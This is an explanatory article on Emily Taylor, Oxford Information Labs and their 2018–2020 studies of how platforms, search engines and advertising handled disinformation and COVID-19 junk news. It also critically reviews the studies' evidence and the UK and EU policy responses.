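# Emily Taylor and Oxford Information Labs on online disinformation

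## Who Emily Taylor is and how Oxford Information Labs studies disinformation

Emily Taylor is a British internet lawyer and the chief executive of Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), a cyber intelligence company in Oxford. Between 2018 and 2020, she and several colleagues published four studies of online disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. As evidence emerged that Russian operatives had used social media to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, governments pressed Facebook, Google and Twitter to act, and the companies responded with a long series of announcements. Taylor's group examined those announcements and asked whether the platforms' changes to their algorithms had made any difference. It then studied search engines and online advertising, which had drawn less scrutiny than social media.

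### From domain names to disinformation

Taylor came to the subject through domain names, the addresses such as bbc.co.uk that people type to reach a website. In auDA's *Leaders of Tech Q&A*, an October 2023 interview by Australia's domain name administrator, she said she started out as an actor, gave it up after a couple of years and retrained as an intellectual property lawyer in London. She then moved to a firm in Oxford that had Nominet, which ran the .uk domain, as a client. She recalled that nobody understood Nominet. She joined it as its first in-house lawyer and developed its service for resolving disputes over names. She was Nominet's director of legal and policy from 2000 to 2009, according to Chatham House's profile *Emily Taylor*.

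Through the job she became involved in internet governance, the long-running negotiations among governments, companies and engineers over how to run the internet's shared systems. She sat on the advisory group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum from 2006 to 2012. From 2010 she chaired a review of WHOIS, the record of who has registered each domain name, for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. She later wrote about platforms, and in 2016 the Canadian think tank CIGI and Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, published her paper *The Privatization of Human Rights*, on consent, automation and neutrality.

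Taylor is a former editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, an academic journal that Chatham House launched with the publisher Taylor & Francis in 2015. Most biographies of her still call her its editor. She edited it for years, and introduced an issue as late as January 2025. The contents list for the January 2026 issue at RePEc, a bibliographic database, includes an introduction by Tim Stevens and a conversation with Taylor and Joyce Hakmeh as the journal's "former editors".

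She still runs OXIL in 2026. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker biography, *Emily Taylor*, also names her as founder and chief executive of the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies and public bodies share data about scams. Chatham House lists her as an associate fellow. She is a founder of the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that OXIL set up to support research on the domain name system, and has served as its chief executive. World Politics Review, where she once wrote a weekly column, also lists her as a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute and an affiliate professor at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. That entry is undated, so it is less certain that she still holds either post.

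### A company working with a university

Oxford Information Labs (OXIL) is a private company registered in England. It is not part of the University of Oxford, though its name and list of co-authors could suggest otherwise. It describes itself as a "Cyber Intelligence Consultancy", offering research, security work and policy advice. Emily Taylor's husband, Lucien Taylor, is its founder and chief technology officer. A separate non-profit company, OXIL Research, now carries out some of its research.

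The university is involved through the Oxford Internet Institute, a research department that studies the social effects of the internet. The institute housed the Computational Propaganda project, now DemTech, and convened the Oxford Technology and Elections Commission (OxTEC). The project, the commission and NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, published the four studies.

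- November 2018, for the NATO centre: Taylor, Walsh and Bradshaw (2018), in *Industry Responses to the Malicious Use of Social Media*, catalogued 125 announcements by Facebook, Google and Twitter.
- October 2019, for OxTEC: Hoffmann, Taylor and Bradshaw (2019), in *The Market of Disinformation*, used the experience of digital marketers to judge the platforms' algorithm changes.
- November 2019, for the Computational Propaganda project: Taylor and Hoffmann (2019), in *Industry Responses to Computational Propaganda and Social Media Manipulation*, adapted the NATO study to cover six platforms. It came out a year later but covers a shorter period, which ends in April 2018.
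- August 2020, for the same project: Taylor, Neudert and colleagues (2020), in *Follow the Money*, traced how search and advertising sustained junk news about COVID-19. The other two authors, in order, were Stacie Hoffmann and Philip N. Howard.

Stacie Walsh and Stacie Hoffmann are the same person, since Oxford Information Labs credits the 2018 study to Hoffmann. So she worked on all four studies, as Taylor did, and was first author of the one about algorithms. Oxford Information Labs' profile *Emily Taylor* lists a related paper that Mona Elswah led. Elswah's team looked at comments on Canadian YouTube news channels during the pandemic and found that most commenters discussed the virus in neutral terms, while 77% of comments on junk news channels were partisan.

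Samantha Bradshaw linked the company to the university from the first study onward. In 2018 she was a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute and a researcher on the Computational Propaganda project, while Taylor and Hoffmann worked at OXIL. The NATO centre included their study in a collection on the misuse of social media, for which Bradshaw, Lisa-Maria Neudert and Howard wrote about government responses. Howard directed the institute, led the European Research Council grant behind the Computational Propaganda project and chaired OxTEC, which the institute launched in April 2019 to examine how to protect elections. Taylor was one of OxTEC's researchers. Her company then produced *The Market of Disinformation* on OxTEC's behalf, according to the commission's 2019 announcement, *Self-regulation of social media platforms failing to curb disinformation*. By 2020 the OXIL and university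 researchers were writing together.

### Commercial and institutional ties

Several of Taylor's organisations have relationships with companies that her research discusses. The DNS Research Federation lists Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, as partners, with Meta also holding a place on its advisory committee. Its project funders include the security company CrowdStrike and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Google was also the first founding member of the Global Signal Exchange and contributed funding, AI capabilities and data on abuse to it. Taylor called Google's support "a game-changer for our work" in the DNS Research Federation's launch announcement. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported a recent OXIL Research report on scams.

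The disinformation studies examine Google and Facebook most closely, and the authors judged both companies' measures inadequate. Google began backing the exchange in 2024, four years after the last study. The federation's list of partners is undated. The 2018 to 2020 studies had other sponsors. The European Research Council and the Ford Foundation supported the six-platform paper, and the NATO centre published the first study with a notice that it did not represent NATO's opinions or policies.

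Taylor also co-founded Netistrar, an ICANN-accredited company that registers domain names for customers. According to Netistrar's profile *Emily Taylor*, she is responsible for its legal and compliance work. Her team advises the British government on technical standards. Hakmeh, the other former editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, was until recently deputy director of Chatham House's security programme and has since joined OXIL as a senior associate. British cyber policy is a small field, and the same few people often work as researchers, editors and advisers.

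### The terms

Taylor and Hoffmann avoided the phrase "fake news" because people apply it to almost anything, including invented stories, clickbait, honest mistakes and unwelcome opinions. The usual distinction is between disinformation, which is intended to deceive, and misinformation, which is false or misleading but not intended to deceive. For example, a website that invents a cure to sell pills is spreading disinformation, while a worried aunt who forwards the article to her family is spreading misinformation.

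An *information operation* is an organised effort, often by a state, to influence an audience through deceptive or covert communication. *State media* are outlets that a government funds and editorially controls, such as Russia's RT and Sputnik. RT's ownership is public, so an article on its site is not covert in itself, but a network of accounts posing as ordinary readers to promote the article would be. Such a network would be an example of *coordinated manipulation*, in which several accounts or sites act together while hiding their connection. *Computational propaganda* is the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread manipulative political content online. Taylor and Hoffmann adopted a version of this definition that replaces human curation with big data analytics.

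*Junk news* is the Oxford researchers' term for sites that regularly publish deceptive or extreme content presented as news. In the 2020 study, a site qualified if it failed at least three of five tests: professionalism, style, credibility, bias and counterfeit (imitating real news outlets). The term describes a source, so a junk news site may well publish some true stories. *Self-regulation* means the rules and measures that platforms adopt and enforce without being legally required to. *Generative AI* refers to models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The four studies do not cover it, but Taylor discusses it in her later commentary.

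The remaining terms come from marketing. *Organic reach* is the audience a post gains without payment, through sharing and the platform's ranking. Suppose a campaign pays Facebook to show a video to 10,000 people in one town, and 400 of them share it, which brings it to another 6,000 people. The campaign's paid reach is 10,000 and its organic reach is 6,000. The difference matters for regulation because a public archive of political advertisements would contain the advertisement but no record of its organic reach. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that much of the policy debate had concerned paid advertising, and they wanted it to cover the unpaid spread of content too.

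*Search engine optimisation* (SEO) covers techniques for making a site rank higher in search results, and links are central to it. A search engine generally treats each link to a site, or *backlink*, as a vote for that site, and gives more weight to votes from sites with strong reputations. For example, two new websites might publish near-identical articles about a miracle cure. Nobody links to the first, but two popular blogs link to the second, as does a university lecturer on a page warning students about medical fraud. People who search for the cure are now more likely to see the second site near the top, partly because of the lecturer's link. She could have avoided helping the site by adding a "no follow" instruction, code that tells search engines to ignore a link.

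*Domain authority* is a marketing-industry score, from 1 to 100, that estimates how well a site will rank in search, based largely on links to the site. Google does not issue it. Taylor and colleagues took their scores from SEMrush, a commercial SEO tool, and noted that rival firms calculate similar scores with different results. The score is useful for comparing sites on the same scale, but it cannot be used to predict where a given page will appear in a given search.

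### Following the distribution

OXIL's studies of disinformation start from distribution, meaning how a post or website reaches people. Much other research starts from accounts or claims. Researchers who count bots collect posts from a platform, estimate which accounts are automated and work out how much of the conversation those accounts produce. Fact-checkers establish whether a particular statement is true.

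Platforms treat their ranking code as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot inspect an algorithm to see whether a promised change took place or worked. Hoffmann and colleagues turned instead to people whose income depends on noticing such changes. Digital marketers constantly test what makes a page rise in Google's results or a post spread on Facebook, and producers of disinformation often use the same techniques. The researchers reasoned that if a new algorithm had seriously obstructed those techniques, marketers would have had to change how they work. They read the industry's reports and interviewed nine experts, four of them digital marketers. The researchers called their insights "incomplete and heuristic".

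The reasoning is incomplete because a platform could demote particular sites, or stories that fact-checkers have marked as false, without demoting a shoe company's posts. Marketers would then notice little even if disinformation had lost much of its audience. Their testimony is good evidence about techniques that everybody uses, but weaker evidence about measures that target specific content.

For the two inventories of industry responses, the authors sorted company announcements into ten categories, from algorithm changes to support for journalism. They compared these announcements with the platforms' terms of service, the contracts that set out what each platform may do to a user's posts. The terms were public, but nobody outside the companies could see how moderators made their decisions.

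The 2020 study is the closest to Taylor's earlier work, because its unit of analysis is the domain name. For 830 news sites, the team recorded how many links led to each one and what code it used to suit search engines and social networks. For the leading 100 professional and 100 junk sites, they also recorded which advertising platforms appeared on the home page. They needed no data from the platforms. These measures indicate how easily people can find a site and how it may earn money, but not how many people read or believed it. The method also depends on fact-checking, because the team decided which sites were junk using the Oxford project's existing classification and the verdicts of a dozen fact-checking services, including Snopes, PolitiFact and BBC Reality Check.

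## What the platforms promised and whether their algorithm changes worked

The 2018 NATO study covers 125 announcements that Facebook, Google and Twitter made between November 2016 and September 2018. Taylor and colleagues relied mainly on the companies' official blogs, with some news reports. One announcement could fall into several of their ten categories, so a single Facebook post about hiring moderators, deleting fake accounts and labelling political advertisements would add one to each of three rows in this table.

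| Type of measure | Facebook | Google | Twitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing rules | 42 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
| Partnerships and research | 28 | 19 | 7 | 54 |
| Algorithm changes and AI | 28 | 17 | 8 | 53 |
| Transparency | 31 | 11 | 9 | 51 |
| Human moderation | 23 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Fact-checking and flagging | 19 | 9 | 1 | 29 |
| Support for journalism | 8 | 15 | 1 | 24 |
| Media literacy | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
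| Data protection | 16 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Easier reporting by users | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| All announcements | 80 | 26 | 19 | 125 |

The table counts mentions, so it reflects what the companies wanted to talk about more than what they did. A plan to hire thousands of moderators counts the same as a plan for one school programme. Facebook and Twitter mostly promised to enforce rules they already had. Before the French presidential election of 2017, for instance, Facebook took action against more than 30,000 fake accounts. Google emphasised journalism and education more, and one of its measures was a tool to help newspapers gain subscribers. That may well help newspapers, but it only indirectly addresses false stories at the top of search results.

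Judging by the timing, the authors thought the companies were reacting to bad press. Google adjusted its ranking and autocomplete after reports that Holocaust denial sites were among its top results. Twitter deleted millions of followers from celebrity accounts days after revelations about fake accounts. Facebook restricted outside developers' access to its data after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data to target voters.

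### Old rules, newly enforced

Taylor and colleagues found no major changes on disinformation in the platforms' terms of service, where a lasting change of policy ought to appear. Only Facebook added new language, introducing the phrase "false news" into its Community Standards in May 2018 and committing to demote such news but not remove it.

The authors concluded that the companies had long had the power to act but had failed to use it. All three could already take down a post or suspend an account without notice. Twitter could apply its spam ban to bots, since both bots and spammers repeatedly post unwanted messages. But terms vague enough to cover everything also leave users unsure what to expect. The authors wanted the companies to specify which posts they would demote, whether they would notify the person who had posted them, and how that person could appeal.

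All three companies did rewrite their terms in May 2018, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, came into force that month. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation had much less effect. All three companies signed it, but the signatories had written it themselves and it mostly restated what they were already doing.

Taylor and Hoffmann used 73 documents and 37 policies for the adapted version, which also covers LinkedIn and Reddit and treats YouTube separately from its owner, Google. They added a dated list of each company's announcements, with few measures at first and many from the spring of 2017. They also listed measures in thirteen countries outside the United States, all of them by Facebook or Google. For example, Facebook tested a button in Canada that let people see every advertisement a page was running, and planned to bring it to the United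 States by the summer of 2018.

Reddit and Twitter had stricter rules against falsehoods in paid advertisements than in ordinary users' posts. Reddit required advertisers to provide true and accurate information, a much stricter standard than it set for users' posts. Twitter banned false and misleading advertisements, while its terms warned users that they might come across deceptive posts.

The finding that the terms hardly changed is weaker than it looks. During the period the six-platform paper covers, neither Facebook nor YouTube published earlier versions of its policies, which Taylor and Hoffmann acknowledged limited their comparison. LinkedIn also added a ban on sharing "false information" in May 2018. The counts are approximate too. The LinkedIn chronology lists under December 2016 a BBC report that the bibliography dates to December 2015, before the study period began.

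Taylor and Hoffmann thought the main questions about removing content were who decides and by what process. They wanted the companies to work out the answers openly with governments, researchers and others. They accepted that there might be benefits to leaving some content up and taking other content down, but did not argue that platforms should simply remove more.

### Asking the marketers

*The Market of Disinformation*, by Hoffmann and colleagues, draws on marketers' experience and focuses on Google Search and Facebook's News Feed, which together accounted for 52% of the $110 billion spent annually on digital marketing. The interviewees included marketers, a former elections official and a human rights expert. The researchers also invited Britain's main parties and campaigners, without success, so they had little direct evidence from the people who run election campaigns.

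The main Google change that Hoffmann and colleagues examined was a March 2017 update that the industry nicknamed "Fred". It demoted pages with low-quality content, aggressive advertising or a poor visitor experience. They considered it minor. An earlier update had forced owners to rebuild whole sites for mobile phones, whereas the only new task that marketers reported since 2016 was refreshing the keywords on old pages. Sites with an already good reputation could also recover from a demotion more easily than a new site could rise in the rankings.

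Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would favour "meaningful interactions", such as comments, replies and posts that people send each other in Messenger. Marketers soon found a way to exploit this. Suppose a campaign wants undecided voters to see a video attacking a plan to close a road to cars. It first shows the video to motorists, who fill the comments with angry replies. Once the algorithm has registered this engagement, the campaign aims the video at the undecided voters, who are now more likely to see it. Hoffmann and colleagues worried that Facebook was rewarding conflict and so making politics more polarised. Their citations for this technique all lead back to one anonymous interviewee, however, so it is hard to know how common it was.

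Facebook's restrictions on data had a similar result. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, marketers relied more on data from outside Facebook to build profiles of the people they wanted to reach. They then used Facebook's own advertising tools to find others like them. Two interviewees said these techniques had become more common, and the authors called this the "Cambridge Analytica Effect".

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the platforms had made fewer algorithm changes than the announcements implied, and that the effects were short-lived. They did not say how many changes took place, and could hardly have known without seeing the code. In its press release, OxTEC overstated the number of announcements, referring to over 125 "aimed at demoting disinformation and junk news". The inventory contained exactly 125, and only 53 of them mentioned algorithms or AI.

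### One change from announcement to effect

Several firms measured engagement before and after Facebook's January 2018 change, so it is a good test of the claim that the effects were short-lived. Facebook announced that news would fall from about 5% of the News Feed to 4%, according to Nieman Lab's *Two months post news feed tweak real news is not drowning* (2018).

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that average organic engagement then fell from eight shares per post to four or fewer, citing a report by BuzzSumo, a company that tracks sharing. But Search Engine Journal explained that BuzzSumo had compared posts from 2015 with posts from 2017, so Facebook's later change cannot have caused the halving. According to Nieman Lab, BuzzSumo suggested that engagement fell because more articles were competing for attention, people were sharing more privately, and Facebook had repeatedly adjusted its algorithm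 to limit viral stories.

Evidence from early 2018 is more useful, though mixed. Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* reported data from Facebook's own analytics firm that showed steep falls in engagement for publishers such as 9gag and Distractify. LittleThings, which published feel-good stories for women, closed after losing 75% of its organic traffic from Facebook. But Harvard's Shorenstein Center cited a fall of only 6% in Facebook traffic to publishers as a whole since the beginning of January. The change did affect which posts succeeded. Comments rose from an average of about 5% of the engagement on the top 100 posts to more than 11% after the change, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

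For evidence of the recovery, Hoffmann and colleagues relied on NewsWhip, another firm that tracks engagement. NewsWhip's *What to know about the Facebook Algorithm before 2019* (2018) found that the 25 leading sites of August 2018 had thrived that year. This is not surprising, because a site that had lost most of its audience would not have been among the top 25. The Drum's *NewsWhip study downplays fears Facebook algorithm change will kill publishers* (2018) pointed out that NewsWhip did not highlight how smaller pages were doing. The article also noted that Bored Panda, which Hoffmann and colleagues listed as declining, was already losing engagement before the change.

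Later figures support Hoffmann and colleagues better. Nieman Lab (2019) reported NewsWhip's finding that engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. If engagement in 2017 was 100, it was about 73 in 2018 and 110 in early 2019. Engagement fell substantially and then fully recovered, much as they had described, although the BuzzSumo figure they used for the dip was the wrong one.

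### Whether junk news lost its audience

These figures cover publishers of all kinds, from Fox News to LADbible, so they cannot show whether disinformation in particular became more or less visible. Bradshaw (2019), a co-author of *The Market of Disinformation*, tested this more directly for Google in *Disinformation optimised*. She took 29 junk news sites widely shared on social media around the 2018 US midterm elections and used SpyFu, a commercial SEO tool, to estimate how many search terms brought up each site.

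The number fell sharply from August 2017. Eight mainstream news sites, including those of the BBC and the New York Times, had no such fall and gradually gained visibility. After almost a year the leading junk sites had partly recovered but remained well below their level around the 2016 election. Bradshaw concluded that Google's changes had at least partly worked, and that Google would have to keep adjusting as the sites adapted.

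Marketers had barely noticed Google's changes, yet junk news sites lost much of their visibility over the same period, which seriously weakens the inference from marketing. Hoffmann and colleagues cited an earlier version of Bradshaw's work, but they stressed the recovery and judged the changes inadequate. The sites had regained only part of their lost visibility, however, so they were still less visible than before.

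Bradshaw's evidence is limited because SpyFu's estimates depend on proprietary methods and most of the 29 sites were on the political right. The fall also began five months after Fred, so it is unclear which of Google's changes caused it. Demotion makes little difference to people who search for "breitbart" because they want to read Breitbart, and Bradshaw found that such searches brought junk sites most of their traffic.

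There was less evidence about Facebook. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that few if any studies had audited whether its measures reduced disinformation. They pointed to the conspiracy site InfoWars, whose Facebook page had strong engagement until the company banned it in the summer of 2018. The algorithm had failed to suppress this well-known source, though a single page can't show whether the measures worked overall.

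OxTEC's press release quoted Hoffmann and Howard but no one from the platforms. Facebook answered a similar criticism from Avaaz, a campaign group that had found false election stories circulating widely. The journalist Mathew Ingram reported that a Facebook spokesperson cited other studies in which the amount of fake news on the platform had fallen since 2016, and mentioned the company's investment in warning labels. Both sides could be right, because false stories may have declined since 2016 and still reached many people.

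In the press release, Howard said that self-regulation had fundamentally failed to improve the quality of information online. The marketers' evidence does not support so broad a claim, since it mainly concerns techniques that everybody uses. Hoffmann went further and said that self-regulation had only succeeded in raising the platforms' profits, because lower organic reach forced advertisers to pay more. But one of the marketers dated the first major cut in organic reach for Facebook pages to 2014, two years before the election that prompted the promises, so self-regulation did not start the trend, though it may have added to it.

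### From platforms to election law

Hoffmann and colleagues addressed their eight recommendations to the UK Electoral Commission, which oversees campaign finance. They thought Parliament was unlikely to reform election law soon, whereas the commission could issue guidance under its existing powers.

They wanted registered campaigners to put an imprint, a statement of who is responsible, on organic posts as well as advertisements. They also suggested that campaigners submit the different versions of each message and data about its target audience. A public register of official social media accounts, voluntary at first, would help voters and fact-checkers spot impostors.

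Spending returns would include staff costs and itemised digital invoices, and the reporting threshold would fall, because online campaigning can be very cheap. In 2014 a man spent $1.70 on three weeks of Facebook advertisements targeted only at his flatmate.

The authors also considered the maximum fine of £20,000 per offence too small to deter a wealthy campaign. Their example was Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group that was fined £70,000. They calculated its disputed expenses at £480,984, which is probably too high because it includes all of the £246,000 that the group paid to a consultancy, and the authors did not know how much of that it should have reported. They proposed setting fines as a percentage of a campaign's spending or funds, and restricting the use of sensitive data by campaigns that broke the rules.

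The remaining recommendations concerned incentives for good behaviour, cooperation with regulators abroad, and a power to warn the public about serious foreign activity during an election. Most of the package would bind only campaigners who register. A foreign operation posing as a group of local voters would not register its accounts or add an imprint to its posts, and the authors accepted that a regulator could do little about posts by ordinary users. Their proposals would do more to make legitimate campaigns transparent than to stop covert disinformation.

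The UK has since adopted some of these ideas. The Elections Act 2022 requires parties, candidates and registered campaigners to put imprints on their digital material, including organic posts, and in July 2025 the government proposed raising the maximum fine to £500,000. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to deal with illegal content, including some foreign interference, but they have no general duty to remove legal falsehoods.

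The EU has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. In July 2025 a strengthened version of the voluntary code on disinformation became a benchmark for complying with that law. Twitter, now X, had left the code in 2023 under Elon Musk. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Facebook had mentioned fact-checking or flagging in 19 of the 80 announcements that Taylor and colleagues counted.

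## How search and advertising sustained COVID-19 junk news

In late January 2020 Twitter banned Zero Hedge, a site that mixes finance with conspiracy theories, after the site published an article accusing a Chinese scientist of helping to engineer the coronavirus as a bioweapon. The article stayed on the site, and on 24 May it was at the top of Google's results for "coronavirus bioweapon". *Follow the Money*, by Taylor and colleagues, opens with this case. A site banned from a social network keeps its search traffic and advertising income unless search engines and advertising companies act too.

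The study describes how links from other sites help a junk news site earn money. If hundreds of sympathetic blogs link to a site claiming that phone masts spread the virus, and the site's owner adds code that helps search engines read its pages, the site rises in the search results and more people visit. An advertising network places ads on each page and pays the owner part of what the advertisers spend.

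Taylor's team did not systematically measure search positions, visits or income, so for these it relied on the SEO industry's beliefs about how search works.

### How the team chose and measured the sites

Most of the 830 sites came from an Oxford Internet Institute directory of sites people shared during the 2016 and 2018 US elections and the 2019 European election. The team added sites whose coronavirus stories fact-checkers had marked as false, along with six known anti-vaccine sources. It classed 275 sites as junk news and disinformation and used the other 555, which were professional news sites, for comparison.

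The counts in the supplement by Taylor and colleagues imply that about a third of the 275 junk sites were included only because fact-checkers had flagged them. Every site had covered the coronavirus as recently as April 2020, but a mention in a headline or article counted as coverage. A site labeled junk in 2016 could therefore appear in a study of COVID-19 junk news even if its reporting on the virus was accurate.

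The team took domain authority scores and backlink counts from SEMrush in April 2020 and repeated the analysis on 23 May. It ranked the sites on both measures, averaged the two ranks and selected the top 100 in each group. Between 16 April and 23 May, researchers opened those 200 home pages and noted which advertising platforms DuckDuckGo's ad blocker detected. The advertising figures therefore cover only the 100 most prominent of the 275 junk sites.

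| Measure | Professional news, top 100 | Junk news, top 100 | RT | Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain authority | 79 on average | 66 on average | 82 | 79 |
| Backlinks | 151 million on average | 16 million on average | 149 million | 116 million |
| Backlinks that search engines follow | 87% | 89% | 92% | 84% |
| Google advertising | 59% of sites | 61% of sites | Detected | Detected |
| Amazon advertising | 22% of sites | 15% of sites | Not detected | Not detected |

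The junk group included the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, both of which fact-checkers had flagged. RT ranked first in that group for authority and backlinks, and its score equalled those of Politico and Italy's la Repubblica. Sputnik tied with Breitbart and the left-wing site AlterNet. No other state outlet appears in the published lists of the top 20 junk sites.

Professional sites scored well ahead of junk sites on authority and links, so the study does not show that junk news outperformed professional news in search. The junk sites led only on smaller measures, such as code suited to Google, Facebook and Twitter, and by less than ten percentage points. The authors were more concerned that 82% of the junk sites scored above 60, a level they called excellent. They took that threshold from an SEO company's blog and from Moz, a rival of SEMrush, so it may not suit SEMrush's figures.

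### Where the links came from

The Hal Lindsey Report, a US evangelical site, supplied about 371 million of the 949 million links to the ten most-linked junk sites, or 39%. The text of *Follow the Money* puts its share of the links at 80–95% for seven of the ten sites, but the paper's table shows a share that high for only three. Its share of the links to RT was 9%.

Google is unlikely to count a hundred million links from one site as a hundred million votes, and it may also penalise the sites they point to. Williams and Carley, in *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2023), found that low-quality websites had generated millions of links to pro-Kremlin "pseudo" think tanks, but Google's algorithm appeared to be demoting those think tanks.

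Artificial links still seem to help unreliable sites more than reliable ones. In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) used a map of 93.9 million domains to simulate removing "link schemes", sites that exist largely to boost others with masses of low-quality links. One of these was conservative-headlines.com, a white supremacist group's site that had given American Thinker 2 million of the links in Taylor's data. They measured the effect on PageRank, the link-based measure on which Google built its early search engine. Removing the schemes lowered PageRank by 10% for unreliable news sites and 2% for reliable ones, so most of the unreliable sites' standing came from other links.

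Some of those other links came from respected institutions. FrontPage Magazine, a far-right, anti-Islam site, had four links from US government domains, 112 from American academic institutions and 66 from Oxford University sites. Georgetown University alone had linked to it 45 times in its research on Islamophobia. Many of these links were years old and had nothing to do with the virus. Links from such institutions were a tiny fraction of the site's 109 million, and the authors said nobody could measure their effect on its search rank.

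Taylor said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Junk news sites using advertising and web search optimization* (2020) that mainstream sites could make junk news more popular just by citing it, and that governments, academics and technology firms could all take steps to avoid this. This was her most practical proposal, since a university can add a "no follow" instruction to a link without waiting for Google. When the Brazilian news agency Pública investigated the same problem, the operators of some of the official sites it named asked how to change their links, according to Oxford Information Labs' *Interview With Publica (Brazil) Covid Misinformation & Online Advertising*.

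### What the scores reveal about readers

Turvill (2020) wrote in *Google enables Covid-19 disinformation sites to make money, report finds* that some disinformation sites were "equal in search rank" to established news brands. But RT tied with Politico only on SEMrush's overall score, and a tie on that score does not mean the sites had similar audiences.

Scores based on links give a rough idea of which sites attract more visitors. Carragher and colleagues found a strong correlation between PageRank and commercial estimates of traffic to news sites (0.79 for one provider and 0.77 for another). The estimates themselves are uncertain, because only a site's owner knows its real traffic, and one provider's figures were higher than the other's for 97% of the sites.

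Authority also matters less when few reliable pages compete for a search, which researchers call a *data void*. For example, in June 2023 two unreliable sites ranked highly for "pope red shoes human skin", a phrase that few newspapers would have reason to print. "Coronavirus bioweapon" may have been a similar case in early 2020. A site can therefore reach believers in a conspiracy theory through unusual phrases even if it ranks far below the BBC for "coronavirus symptoms".

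Google has tried warning people about low-quality results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches in each of three rounds. In October 2023 Google showed the warning on only 0.021% of them. By September 2024 the warning had disappeared, although many of the searches that used to trigger it still returned unreliable sites.

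People's own choices also affect how much junk news they read. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports that people engaged with more unreliable news than Google's results showed them, which fits Bradshaw's finding about searches for junk sites by name. Better rankings can bring a junk site new readers, though much of its audience is already looking for it.

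### Whether the advertising produced income

Google's advertising was about as common on leading junk sites (61%) as on leading news sites (59%), and the gap is too small to be meaningful. The institute's press release gave "more than 60%" as the share of junk sites using a major platform such as Google or Amazon, but the 61% in the paper is for Google alone.

Even that figure is approximate, because an ad blocker detects advertising code and cannot confirm that any ads were sold. Digiday described an earlier case in which the code for AdSense, Google's advertising service for site owners, was still running on Breitbart. The head of Ghostery, which makes a tracker-detection tool, said that Google was not responding to the site's requests for ads. An ad blocker can also miss advertising. In the Oxford data, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News have no detected advertising,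 although all three sell it.

Taylor and colleagues pointed out that some advertisements pay the site only if a visitor clicks or buys something, so they called the platforms "potential sources" of revenue. They were less careful in their conclusion, where they wrote that the sites "continue to generate revenue from advertising" and that Google and Amazon contribute to the sites' financial success.

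Others have estimated how much such sites earn from advertising. The Global Disinformation Index's *Why is ad tech paying US$25 million to COVID-19 disinfo sites?* (2020) covered nearly 500 sites, and DW named RT among them. According to ThePrint's *Google, Amazon funnel over $20 million to sites spreading coronavirus conspiracies*, $19 million of that year's total would come through Google and about $1.7 million through Amazon. The $25 million averages roughly $52,000 per site, enough to pay a writer or two but not to run a large newsroom. NewsGuard and Comscore estimated that 1.68% of display advertising spending went to misinformation sites of all kinds, or $2.6 billion a year worldwide, according to WARC's *Advertisers spending $2.6 billion on misinformation sites worldwide*. Both totals are estimates because the platforms do not publish what they pay each site.

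The advertising companies could probably afford to lose junk news sites' business. In a 2021 study reported by Tech Policy Press, Bozarth and Budak concluded that the large firms earned relatively little from problematic sites.

### The companies' replies and Taylor's comments

Google told Press Gazette that it had strict policies against harmful content, had recently barred advertising on health content that contradicted scientific consensus, and took immediate action against publishers that broke its rules. It also called a Global Disinformation Index report "flawed" because the report neither explained how it defined disinformation nor listed every site. That objection is weaker against the Oxford study, which explained its criteria and named its leading sites. Press Gazette's report included no reply from Amazon.

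The disagreement is largely about whether to judge a page or a whole site. The magazine Financial Advisor reported that Google removed advertising only from the pages that broke its rules. Under that policy, a false story about vaccines might carry no advertisements but still attract readers who then visit the site's home page, where advertisements do appear. Because Taylor's team checked only home pages, it could not show that Google had broken its own rules, but it did show that those rules allowed well-known junk sites to carry Google's advertising.

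Taylor thought that withdrawing these services could have a huge effect on the sites' finances, according to *Most fake news sites are financed via Google Ads, says survey* (2020), a report of Brazilian press coverage. She accepted that Google was not responsible for how websites optimised their pages, but said its algorithm changes had done little to limit the reach of junk news. *Follow the Money* cannot support her claim about the algorithm changes, because it covers only two months and has no earlier measurements for comparison. Bradshaw's figures, which cover several years, suggest that the changes had more effect than Taylor said.

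In October 2020, Taylor discussed how medical misinformation was leading to tensions between communities, according to the summary of *Emily Taylor on Medical Misinformation on Social media*. None of her studies measured this effect.

### Disputes over the junk news label

Howard told the New York Times that the sites' owners were "hucksters, fraudsters" and that taking the sites down would be a public service. He also suggested that Google and Amazon consider a blacklist, which would seriously harm any misclassified site. NewsBusters' *BLACKLIST* (2020), from a conservative media watchdog, accused the study of smearing conservative outlets and relying on biased fact-checkers. Its main evidence was that PolitiFact had checked Donald Trump 132 times and Joe Biden 23 times. But Trump was president, and the number of checks doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. The top 20 junk sites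 also included left-wing ones, such as AlterNet, Raw Story and CounterPunch.

The treatment of tabloids is harder to defend. Fact-checkers had flagged the Daily Mail and the Daily Express as well as RT and Sputnik, but the team left tabloids out of its comparisons and kept the Russian outlets. The junk group also combined state broadcasters, opinion magazines and health sites, which have little in common apart from being classed as junk.

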